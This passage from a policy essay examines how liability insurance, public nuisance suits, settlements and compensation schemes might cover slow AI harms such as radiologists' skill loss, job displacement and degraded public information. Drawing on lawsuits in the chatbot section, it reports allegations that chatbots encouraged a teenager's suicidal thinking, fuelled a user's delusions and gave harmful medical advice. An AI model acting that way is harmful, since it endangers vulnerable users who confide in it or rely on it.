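The company is too careless because it may not exist to pay in 2052, which is the judgment-proof problem spread over time. Discounting alone does not cause this, since $29.5 million invested at 5% in 2027 would grow to the full $100 million by 2052. Managers may care even less than the table suggests if their bonuses depend on this year's profits.

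Occurrence-based insurance could in principle solve this. The company's 2027 insurer would owe the $100 million whether or not the company survived, so an insurer that foresaw the claim would charge about $29.5 million plus its costs. But insurers might not foresee it, since they badly misjudged their liabilities for asbestos. An insurer that did charge for a harm expected in 2052 would probably lose customers to a competitor that ignored it, and the competitor's lower price would seem justified for more than twenty years.

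A single mutual would have no competitors to undercut it, so it could charge for distant harm, but changes in its membership would cause trouble. Nuclear operators can share costs after an accident partly because reactors run for decades. A developer that joined an AI mutual in 2045 might have to pay for products that others released in 2027, while a member that closed in 2035 paid nothing. The mutual could avoid this by collecting money in advance, but its members would then have to agree on how much harm to expect.

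### Writing a mandate for slow harm

American landfill operators already have to show that they can pay for gradual pollution. In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed an insurance mandate for AI that could also have covered some slow harms. It asked the European Commission to propose a law making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to insure. The law would have covered death, injury, property damage and, up to €1 million, serious non-physical harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. People would have had up to 30 years to claim for personal injury. A radiologist who had lost her skills and her salary would have had at least an arguable case. The Commission left the insurance requirement out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed two years later.

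Lawmakers could therefore draft such a mandate. Insurers would still face the problems of proof and delay, but regular testing could reduce both. Suppose a law required the maker of a mammogram system to insure the skills of the radiologists who use it. Each radiologist would read a set of old scans without AI when her hospital adopted the system, and again every six months. If her score fell by ten points, the insurer would pay $30,000 for retraining.

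At a hospital with 40 radiologists, two such declines a year would cost $60,000, or $1,500 per radiologist. The insurer would have useful data within two or three years. If the maker then hid the system's marks on some scans to keep radiologists in practice, and the declines fell to one a year, the maker's premium could fall by half. The tests would split a loss that builds over a decade into small, dated losses, which insurers know how to price.

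Munich Re, a German insurer, already sells a similar policy for machines, which pays when an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. The radiology policy would apply the same idea to the radiologist using the system. It would pay for some declines caused by age or illness, because nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible. A radiologist could also fail the test on purpose, though she would have little reason to if the money could be spent only on training.

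This design would not work for the translator, because a liability insurer pays only what the developer owes, and the developer owes her nothing. It would not work for the town either, because there is no obvious person to test or pay.

### Whether a catastrophe mandate leaves room for other tools

A mandate limited to catastrophes would leave lawmakers legally free to deal with slow harm in another way. Trout's cap and exclusive liability would apply only to critical occurrences, so a radiologist could still bring whatever claim she has now. Adding slow harm might even make the mandate worse, because the insurer would have to charge for losses it could not estimate, or define them so narrowly that it rarely paid.

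A developer whose insurer inspects it for dangerous capabilities will assign its best safety staff to pass those inspections, and may have fewer people left to study slow harms to users over several years. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but it is plausible because companies tend to work hardest on what someone checks. However, a developer with no insurance mandate might not study its users either.

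Some proposals that accompany the mandates could affect slow harms more directly. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, modeled on one in which pilots report near misses. But a hospital whose staff gradually lose skill has no single event to report. The database would help with such harms only if it also accepted regular measurements, such as the results of tests that staff take without AI.

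Laws that reward inspections could leave victims worse off. An Ohio bill would let licensed private bodies verify AI systems. Courts would then presume that the developer was not liable for harm within the verified category of risk. A claimant could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer engaged in deliberate misconduct, lied to the inspectors, or hid serious risks discovered later. Suppose inspectors verified a mammogram system for "harm to clinical performance" after testing only how accurately it marks scans. A radiologist who had lost her skills would face that presumption in court, even though nobody had tested for that harm.

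## Mass lawsuits over tobacco, opioids, social media and chatbots

Cigarette makers, opioid sellers and, in 2026, the social media company Meta have together promised American governments about $300 billion over harms that built up for years, without any insurance mandate. Together with the asbestos cases, these settlements are the strongest evidence against the claim that liability reaches only sudden incidents. The claimants were mostly states, counties and cities suing over costs to the public, so they did not have to prove what had happened to each victim.

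### How a government sues over harm to everyone

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. A New Mexico trial court gives the example of a polluted stream in its ruling against Meta (First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). If the pollution deprives a hundred landowners of water, they have private complaints, but if it kills the fish in a river where anyone may fish, it is a public nuisance because the whole community has lost a right.

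The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to end it. Abatement addresses present and future harm, and in California a government that seeks it this way cannot recover money it has already spent. In New Mexico, any public officer or private citizen can seek abatement in the state's name. That would remove one obstacle for a town whose news has become unreliable, because its mayor would not need to find a resident with a personal injury.

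Governments can also sue for their own past costs. Suppose a state spends $500 million a year treating heart and lung disease, and epidemiologists attribute 20% of the cases to smoking. The state can claim $100 million a year without showing which patients became ill from smoking, because it paid to treat all of them. Consumer protection laws also let states seek penalties from companies that misled the public, whether or not anyone became ill.

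### Tobacco

Individual smokers began suing cigarette companies in the 1950s and for four decades collected almost nothing, largely because juries thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on smokers' care through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the companies could not easily defend themselves by blaming smokers' choices.

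Internal documents made the companies' position much worse. In the spring of 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were publishing leaked papers from one of them, Brown & Williamson, whose top lawyer had written in 1963 that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". Minnesota's lawsuit then forced the industry to hand over millions more pages.

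In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years, with payments continuing after that. The other four states had already settled for roughly $40 billion. The companies soon raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid much of the settlement cost, although some quit because of the higher prices.

Smokers received none of the settlement money directly, and most of it did not go to health. The Government Accountability Office found that from 2000 to 2005 the states allocated about 30% of it to health care, 23% to covering budget shortfalls and less than 4% to programs to reduce smoking. The settlement made the industry pay for a slow harm but did much less to compensate the people who had suffered it.

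### Opioids

Governments used similar methods against the companies that made, shipped and dispensed opioid painkillers. Their settlements now total more than $50 billion. The largest, which took effect in 2022, requires three distributors and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson to pay up to $26 billion. At least 85% of that money must go toward addressing the opioid epidemic, a condition intended to avoid a repeat of the tobacco settlement.

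Courts have disagreed about whether public nuisance law should cover products. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the state's opioid epidemic, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the order 5–1 in 2021. It held that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer cannot control how people use its product after the sale, and that companies might otherwise be liable forever. The judges asked whether sugar companies would be liable for obesity next. Ohio's highest court also rejected opioid nuisance claims in 2024, because a state statute barred them. But in 2025 a federal appeals court held that West Virginia law allows a court to make a company fund the cleanup of a public nuisance, and the New Mexico judge relied on that decision.

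Oklahoma's point about control is weaker for many AI products. A drug company cannot change a pill already in someone's cabinet, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it overnight for every user. The point still holds for models that anyone can download, because the developer loses control of them on release.

### The first verdict on addictive design

The social media cases of 2026 are closer to AI than the tobacco and opioid cases are, because the product is software and the harm comes from using it. Cigarettes and opioids are chemicals with well-known effects on the body.

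The first jury to decide such a claim heard from a 20-year-old Californian identified as K.G.M. or Kaley. She had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since she was nine, according to The Washington Times (2026). On March 25, 2026, the jury blamed Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, for her depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Half of the award was compensation and half was punishment, and Meta owes 70% of the total. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

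Her lawyers had to avoid Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post. So they attacked the platforms' design, including endless feeds and videos that play automatically, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) required jurors to decide whether YouTube was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and whether that negligence was "a substantial factor" in harming K.G.M. They also had to decide whether YouTube knew, or should have known, that the platform was dangerous for minors and that users would not realize this. The last two questions about YouTube were whether it failed to give a warning that a reasonable company would have given, and whether that failure was also a substantial factor in the harm. According to Good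 Morning America, the jurors answered yes to each of these questions by ten votes to two. They did not have to estimate the probability that K.G.M. would have stayed well without YouTube.

They did not have to find a malfunction either. The platform had played the next video exactly as its engineers intended. The mammogram system that weakens a radiologist's skills also works as intended, and the verdict suggests that this alone would not defeat a negligence claim against its developer. (Deliberate design did, however, allow Meta's insurers to refuse to defend the company.)

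One trial verdict is limited evidence. The judge refused to overturn it in June, but both companies appealed in July. Meta says teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and other juries may find the evidence about other claimants less convincing.

### New Mexico's nuisance case

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 under both consumer protection and nuisance law. In the first part of the case, a jury considered whether Meta had misled the public. It had to count the people under 18 who would not have used the platforms if they had known the risks. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

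A judge heard the nuisance claim without a jury and ruled for the state on August 6, 2026. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory to argue that a court may order the owner to stop the pollution but not to close the factory. The judge used the comparison against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. The harm reached the public because hospitals, schools and the police had to deal with it.

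Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and medical research to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. He attributed the problem to social media in 21% of the children who had one. These figures imply that out of 1,000 children, about 480 have a problem and 100 of them have it because of social media, but nobody can tell which 100. If one of the 480 sued with no evidence beyond these averages, the probability that social media caused her problem would be about one in five, and she would lose under the ordinary rule, while the state could win because it needed to prove only the total harm.

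The estimate relies on a survey from a single year, which cannot easily show whether social media made students unhappy or unhappy students used more of it. Meta's experts testified that the research does not definitively establish a causal effect. The judge found their approach too restrictive and gave weight to other kinds of evidence. These included experiments in which people felt less depressed after cutting back on social media, and testimony from a psychiatrist who treats children in the state.

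Meta's internal documents helped establish what it knew. Witnesses described a report showing that the company knew by 2018 that some of its features were "addictive-like". According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users behaved in ways associated with problematic use.

The judge held that other companies' contributions to the harm did not excuse Meta, but reduced its payment because of them. Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had first asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*) and later for $953 million (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). The state's expert had proposed a 15-year program, but the judge allowed five years, reasoning that a longer program would treat harms that do not yet exist.

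IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares the order to the Superfund law. The comparison fits the fund better than the rest of the order. A waste cleanup removes the waste, but the judge left endless feeds and autoplay in place despite finding that they harmed teenagers. The judge reasoned that banning them at one company could unreasonably damage its business and might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta plans to appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

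### The settlement with 47 states

Three weeks after the New Mexico ruling, Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal ended a federal trial that had begun the week before. The payment equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta also promised daily time limits for children and no push notifications during school hours, although its reforms depend partly on TikTok and YouTube taking similar steps. A federal judge approved the agreement the day it became public, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports.

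Bansal (2026) explains in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that the states in that trial accused Meta of breaking consumer protection laws and illegally collecting children's data. Because they were not suing for personal injury, they could seek penalties without proving that Instagram had made any particular child ill.

A state could use the same approach against an AI company. Suppose a developer advertises that its chatbot "builds writing skills" after its own tests have found that students who use it write worse. Under a law like New Mexico's, misleading 10,000 students could bring penalties of $50 million, and the state would not have to show that a lost skill is an injury. But the claim depends on the advertising, so a developer that promised nothing about skills would be much harder to sue. The penalties would also go to the state, not the students.

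### Chatbots

Lawsuits over chatbots also describe dependence that grows over time, but they typically concern a death or another definite injury. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, said in her lawsuit that he withdrew from family and friends during those months.

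In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families for undisclosed sums. No appeals court had reviewed the ruling, so other courts can still disagree with it.

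Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the chatbot became his closest confidant and encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had misused the product.

Many more lawsuits have followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, filed three against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to try to kill himself (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A Florida pastor says that its medical advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death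 on a schedule ChatGPT gave her for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

A user who spent the same months confiding in a chatbot and lost touch with his friends, but never became ill, would have little to sue over. The chatbot cases are therefore less informative about gradual harm than K.G.M.'s case. Her depression and anxiety developed over years, and her claim did not depend on a death or an accident.

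### How long payment took

The delays between harm and payment varied widely. The starting points below differ, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Harm | Starting point | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Major studies link it to lung cancer, 1950 | Settlement with 46 states, 1998 | 48 |
| Prescription opioids | OxyContin goes on sale, 1996 | Settlement with four companies, 2022 | 26 |
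| Social media, K.G.M. | She starts using YouTube at age 6 | Verdict at age 20, under appeal | 14 |
| Social media, states | Meta knows of "addictive-like" features by 2018 | Settlement with 47 states, 2026 | 8 |
| Character.AI, Garcia | Her son starts using the app, 2023 | Agreement to settle, January 2026 | Under 3 |

Newer cases have moved faster, partly because lawyers could reuse methods from tobacco and opioids. But the shortest delay followed a death, which the family could date and investigate immediately. A student who never learns to write may not discover the problem until she starts work. If she started using a chatbot in 2024 and her case took as long as K.G.M.'s, she would get a verdict in 2038, long after the developer had replaced the model.

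### How the three slow AI harms compare

In the successful cases, the victims had a recognized physical or psychiatric illness, a few companies controlled much of the market, and internal documents showed what those companies knew. Where governments sued for money to repair the damage, they could also show a measurable public cost.

| Harm | Recognized illness or injury | Few main defendants | Evidence of knowledge | Measurable public cost |
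|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opioid addiction | Yes | Three distributors shipped most of the drugs | Yes | Yes |
| Social media addiction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot deaths and injuries | Yes | Yes | Alleged | Not needed for a family's claim |
| Skill erosion | Unsettled | Yes, for general chatbots | Little so far | Possibly, in schools |
| Labor displacement | No | Partly | Yes, in public predictions | Yes |
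| Epistemic degradation | No | Partly | Yes, for errors | Not yet |

Lawsuits over skill erosion have the best prospects, at least where it affects students. School districts are already suing social media companies for money and design changes (Sanganeria, 2026, *California school districts seek money, changes to social media apps in lawsuits*). If a state's public colleges spent $30 million a year on remedial writing classes, and randomized classroom trials attributed a fifth of the demand to chatbots, a fund covering that fifth for five years would come to $30 million, before any reduction for each developer's share. Nobody would have to identify the affected students. Such trials might give the state better evidence than New Mexico had.

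The New Mexico ruling is also a reason for doubt, because the judge found that social media was disrupting classrooms throughout the state, but the fund's five categories cover mental health care, prevention and administration, and none pays for lost learning. Deskilled radiologists would have even more trouble with a nuisance claim, because their losses, like those of the hundred landowners on the polluted stream, are private and do not amount to the loss of a public right.

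Job loss has a measurable public cost, in unemployment benefits and lost taxes, and AI executives have openly predicted it. A state would still struggle to show that anyone had acted unreasonably, because lawful competition is not a wrong. In the factory comparison, a translator's lost job comes from the product rather than the pollution, because translation software displaces her by translating. A court could prevent the loss only by restricting the product, which the New Mexico judge was determined not to do.

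Epistemic degradation fits public nuisance best, since everyone can use reliable public information and nobody owns it, as with the fish in the river. But a lawsuit over false news would target the content itself, which both the California lawyers and the New Mexico judge deliberately avoided. Section 230 may not protect a chatbot's developer, because the developer's own system writes the answers, but the First Amendment would remain an obstacle. The state would also need an estimate like Ward's. He could count students who reported symptoms of depression, but there is no agreed way to count residents who have become worse informed.

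## Paying for gradual harm without a lawsuit: occupational disease and job loss

Even if a government would lose a lawsuit over lost jobs or skills, it can still compensate people directly. Governments have paid for slow harm for more than a century by collecting money from an industry or from taxpayers and paying anyone who meets fixed conditions. Victims do not have to show that anyone acted wrongly, and they often need little evidence about what caused their own loss. The drawback is that a company may pay the same amount whether it causes a lot of harm or very little.

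### Listing diseases instead of proving causes

Under Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897, employers in certain dangerous industries had to pay injured workers modest sums even if nobody had been careless. The Act covered only injury "by accident", which made it harder for workers with diseases to claim. In 1905 the House of Lords decided that a wool worker's anthrax was an accident, because the bacteria had entered his body at a particular moment. That year the Court of Appeal refused compensation for lead poisoning, because the lead had built up gradually.

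Parliament responded in 1906 with a list of six diseases: anthrax, hookworm disease, and poisoning by lead, mercury, phosphorus or arsenic. The Act also named the work that could cause each disease. If a man with lead poisoning had worked with lead, the law presumed that his job had caused it unless the employer proved otherwise. He could claim from the last employer to give him such work, and that employer could seek contributions from others who had employed him during the previous year.

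Britain still uses a list, and the council that advises on additions normally looks for evidence that a job more than doubles the risk of a disease. Some American courts require the same relative risk of 2, but in Britain scientists have to establish it only once for each occupation, and every later claimant benefits.

A list could in principle cover skill erosion. Suppose researchers found that radiologists who had read scans with AI for five years were 2.5 times as likely as their colleagues to fail a test without it. A government could then pay for retraining whenever a radiologist with five years of AI use failed the test. AI would have caused 60% of those failures, so 40% of the money would go to people who would have failed anyway. Lawmakers accept errors like this in exchange for cheap, quick decisions. They can limit the errors by adding conditions. Britain, for example, requires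 ten years in a listed noisy job for industrial deafness claims.

Lists of compensable diseases tend to lag behind the evidence. The 1906 list left out the lung disease silicosis, partly because doctors found it hard to distinguish from tuberculosis, and Parliament did not provide for it until 1918. Skill erosion would be similarly hard to distinguish from other causes of poor performance, because a radiologist can also fail a skills test because of tiredness or age.

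### Black lung benefits

Breathing coal dust for years can cause black lung, a disease that scars miners' lungs. It caused or contributed to about 75,000 American deaths between 1970 and 2016, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026). State workers' compensation schemes rarely paid for the disease. Congress created federal benefits in 1969, a year after an explosion at a West Virginia mine killed 78 men and drew national attention to miners' health.

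A miner must show that he has black lung, that it arose at least partly from coal mining, that he is totally disabled, and that the disease contributed substantially to his disability. Two presumptions help him prove cause. If a miner with the disease worked in coal mines for ten years, the Labor Department presumes that mining caused it. If he worked underground for 15 years and has a disabling lung condition, the department presumes that black lung is the reason for his disability. The mine operator can try to prove otherwise, for example by arguing that smoking was the cause. Congress abolished the 15-year presumption for new claims in 1981 and restored it in 2010.

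The program is still hard to get into. GAO found that the department initially approved only 11% of the almost 53,000 miners' claims that it examined from 2013 to 2024, and 40% of those approvals were appealed, typically by the operator. The median claim took more than three years if it went to an administrative judge and about seven if it reached a federal appeals court. But miners can apply again as the disease gets worse, which suits a slow harm better than a rule that allows only one lawsuit. In all, 2,655 miners succeeded after the department had turned them down for not yet being totally disabled.

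In 2026 a miner with no dependents receives $9,523 a year, and one with three or more receives $19,045. The program also covers treatment for the disease. The basic benefit is about a seventh of the $69,900 that the average miner in coal extraction earned in 2024. About 22,500 miners, survivors and dependents received just over $153 million in total in fiscal year 2025.

The operator that most recently employed the miner generally pays, directly or through an insurer. If the department cannot find a responsible operator, or the operator does not pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays instead. Coal producers finance the fund through a tax of $1.10 a ton on coal from underground mines and 55 cents a ton on coal from surface mines, up to 4.4% of the price. Congress set up the tax so that the coal industry would bear the cost instead of taxpayers, but the tax has never raised enough,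 according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

Congress has at times made the shortfall worse by letting the tax rate fall. It restored the higher rate permanently in 2022, according to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Black Lung Benefits Report* (2026). By September 2024 the fund owed $5.1 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Fourth Circuit shifts black lung claim to trust fund*. The budget request for fiscal year 2026 in the Department of Labor's *Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* includes more for interest on the fund's bonds ($154.5 million) than for benefits ($116.5 million).

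Some of the shortfall comes from operators that went bankrupt. The Labor Department let large operators insure themselves and treated their size as evidence that they could pay. When three of them failed, about $865 million in estimated liabilities moved to the fund, according to GAO. The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2025), which campaigns for miners, says self-insured companies owe more than $600 million in benefits but have set aside only $120 million as security. The Biden administration adopted a rule requiring full security, but the department proposed to repeal it in August 2026, according to WorkCompCentral's *DOL Moves to Repeal 100% Security Requirement for Coal Operators* (2026).

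An AI fund could take on the liabilities of bankrupt developers in the same way, and it might then have to cut payments to victims, as asbestos trusts have done.

### Unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance began in 1935. The states run it, and employers fund it through a payroll tax. A worker who loses her job through no fault of her own typically receives part of her old pay for up to 26 weeks. She qualifies whether the cause was AI, a recession or a new competitor, and she does not have to prove which it was.

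States use experience rating, which means that an employer whose former workers collect more unemployment benefits pays a higher tax rate in later years, up to a maximum. This gives the employer a reason to avoid layoffs, though often a weak one.

Suppose a translation agency has 20 employees in a state that taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay. It lays off five translators, who each collect $8,000 in benefits, and its tax rate rises from 2% to the maximum of 5.4%. The agency now pays $5,670 a year for its 15 remaining employees, instead of the $2,100 it would have paid at the old rate. The extra $3,570 a year would take about eleven years to cover the $40,000 that the state paid out. If the agency was already paying the maximum rate, the layoffs would not raise its tax rate. The economist Robert Topel estimated in 1983 that incomplete experience rating accounted for roughly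 30% of unemployment from temporary layoffs.

Experience rating does not help people who are never hired. If the same agency shrinks to 15 employees by not replacing translators who leave, its rate stays at 2%. A graduate who would have taken one of those jobs probably cannot claim benefits, because she has not earned enough to qualify. Raising the tax on layoffs could make her position worse, since firms adopting AI would have more reason to freeze hiring instead of laying people off. This weakness is serious if AI mostly affects junior hiring, as early evidence suggests.

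Freelancers also fall outside the ordinary system. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, a draft bill from October 2026, would create a "jobseeker's allowance" for people without regular coverage, including gig workers (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). An allowance like this could also cover graduates, depending on its final terms. The bill would extend ordinary benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). That extension would not help workers if AI destroyed their occupation while the national rate stayed at 4.5%.

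AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that replacing workers with AI would leave fewer people paying into social insurance programs just as more people needed them.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance and wage insurance

Congress has compensated workers for job losses caused by lawful competition before. In 1962 it created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which funded training, job-search help and income support for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. TAA served more than 5 million workers from 1974 onward, according to United Steelworkers' *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024).

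Workers applied as a group, and the Labor Department investigated whether imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The statute defined this as a cause that was important but not necessarily more important than any other. The test was much easier to meet than the courts' more-likely-than-not rule. A similar test for AI would clearly cover the translator whose agency replaced her with software.

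Studies have reached different conclusions about whether TAA helped. In a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department, the research firm Mathematica found that four years after losing their jobs, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than similar unemployed workers. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases had gone, more or less at random, to lenient or strict investigators. He estimated that workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the annual gain faded over time. Hyman's method better accounts for the possibility that participants had worse prospects to begin with. Mathematica's shorter follow-up also gave more weight to the years participants spent training instead of earning. Solon and Gramm, who oppose new safety-net programs for AI, argue that earlier attempts to ease such transitions did little for the workers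 and raised costs for society.

The evidence is more encouraging for one part of TAA, wage insurance, which pays people who take a new job at lower pay. Workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. A 55-year-old translator whose pay fell from $50,000 to $35,000 a year would get $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) discusses a study in which three economists compared workers on either side of the age limit. They found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total, and that extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits covered the program's cost.

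TAA lapsed anyway when the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups on July 1, 2022, under a termination clause in the law. The program used to certify more than 100,000 workers a year, but by fiscal year 2023 it had only 6,886 participants. A bill to revive it, with 29 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans, has been in committee since March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026). A program that Congress has to renew may well expire while the slow harm it addresses continues.

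Several proposals would do something similar for AI. Wyden's bill would give up to 26 extra weeks of support to workers who retrain after technology displaces them. Marinescu, in *Resilient by Design*, proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance" that combines longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* also calls for federal wage insurance.

If benefits depend on AI having caused the layoff, someone has to decide whether it did. Employers know most about the cause, but what they report may depend on the consequences. An employer that would owe a tax for an AI layoff has reason to blame weak demand, whereas one that wants better benefits for its departing staff has reason to blame AI. The workforce provisions of the Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, could provide some evidence. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI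 Act* (2026), they would require better data and forecasts, and disclosure when AI is a substantial factor in certain mass layoffs. However, they would not pay anyone, and disclosing layoffs would not reveal jobs that employers never advertised.

### Levies on AI companies

Most of the 2026 proposals would raise money from the AI industry as a whole. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a tax on data centers' water use to public ownership. The table shows the main proposals that would help workers or share AI's gains.

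| Proposer | Who would pay | Rate | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar and two colleagues, August | Large AI companies | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue, whichever raises more; higher when unemployment exceeds 5% | Public jobs in housing, infrastructure and care |
| Sen. Mark Kelly, September | Large technology companies | Three taxes, on AI use, digital advertising and excess profits | Training, small businesses, and unemployment benefits of at least 75% of pay for 26 weeks |
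| Sen. Ron Wyden, October | Data center operators | A low single-digit percentage | Help for displaced workers |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders, June | AI companies with annual sales above $200 million | 50%, once, in shares | Dividends to the public, health care, education and housing |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI companies | 3% of revenue from model use | Redistribution, with no details |

Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process. The rates for Casar's bill and Amodei's suggestion come from *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The details of Kelly's and Sanders's bills come from Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), and Wyden's rate comes from *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would also create a temporary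 fund for workers, but it would raise the money from AI infrastructure to avoid taxing the use of AI directly. None of these bills has passed.

A levy can help people who could never win a lawsuit. Casar's program would create jobs when unemployment rose, so a graduate could apply for one without showing that she had lost an earlier opportunity because of AI.

The tax might not pay for much. At a 3% rate, it would raise $3 billion from every $100 billion of taxable revenue, enough to pay 300,000 workers $10,000 each. Kelly would start his fund with $30 billion from the Treasury, which the taxes would repay over time. But they could raise less than expected, as the coal fund's taxes did.

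The levy would also have little effect on an employer's decision to automate. If an agency replaces a translator costing $50,000 a year with software costing $5,000, a 3% tax adds $150 to the price and reduces the agency's annual saving from $45,000 to $44,850. If the translator then takes a job that pays $15,000 a year less, making up her loss would require the tax from 100 such licenses. The developer would owe the same $150 if its software helped a translator work faster and she kept her job.

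Casar's rising rate does not solve this problem. If a company sells a tenth of the country's AI services and its product alone pushes up unemployment, its competitors pay 90% of the resulting tax increase. One provision does connect the tax to job losses. A company that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, owes the tax if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

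Kelly's tax on AI use has a different problem, because the amount of data processed may not reflect how much human work AI replaces. His bill defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data, which Leahey (2026), a tax commentator, calls an odd choice. Ten kilobytes holds about 1,700 words, or most of a day's work for a translator. A short video of 20 megabytes would count as 2,000 units but might not replace any workers.

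Economists have objected to AI taxes more generally. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect a specific AI tax to slow adoption without raising enough to fix the government's finances. They would prefer to reform how the country taxes capital. The Tax Foundation favors taxing the profits from AI and warns that penalizing data centers could drive investment overseas. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that workers can gain from rising wages even if owners of capital gain more.

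Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, accepts that a tax on AI may slow adoption and sees this as partly an advantage, because workers would have more time to adapt. He also argues that the present system favors automation because employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI. Ramzanali points out that leading AI developers were not yet profitable in 2026, so profit taxes might come too late for the first displaced workers. These are reasonable arguments for raising revenue from AI, but the payroll-tax argument is a stronger case for taxing labor and machines equally than for a special tax on one technology.

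A layoff tax or a surcharge for displaced workers, both of which Ramzanali lists, would give employers a stronger incentive to avoid layoffs. But employers could avoid either charge by not hiring, which is also the weakness of experience rating. Lawmakers could instead tax any fall in a firm's headcount, but that would also penalize a bakery that had lost customers.

Compensation funds could work better for gradual illness. Tran discusses vaccine injury programs as a model for AI. The main American program collects 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents and pays people who develop a listed injury within a set time. An AI version could pay a patient whose kidneys failed after years of slightly excessive lithium doses from a faulty AI system. But the public interest in vaccination justifies sharing its risks, and Tran questions whether the same is true of private AI products.

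### Duties to preserve skill and measure decline

Money is often the wrong remedy for lost skills. A $15,000 payment does not help a radiologist find tumors or help her patients. Aviation regulators have tried to prevent skill loss instead.

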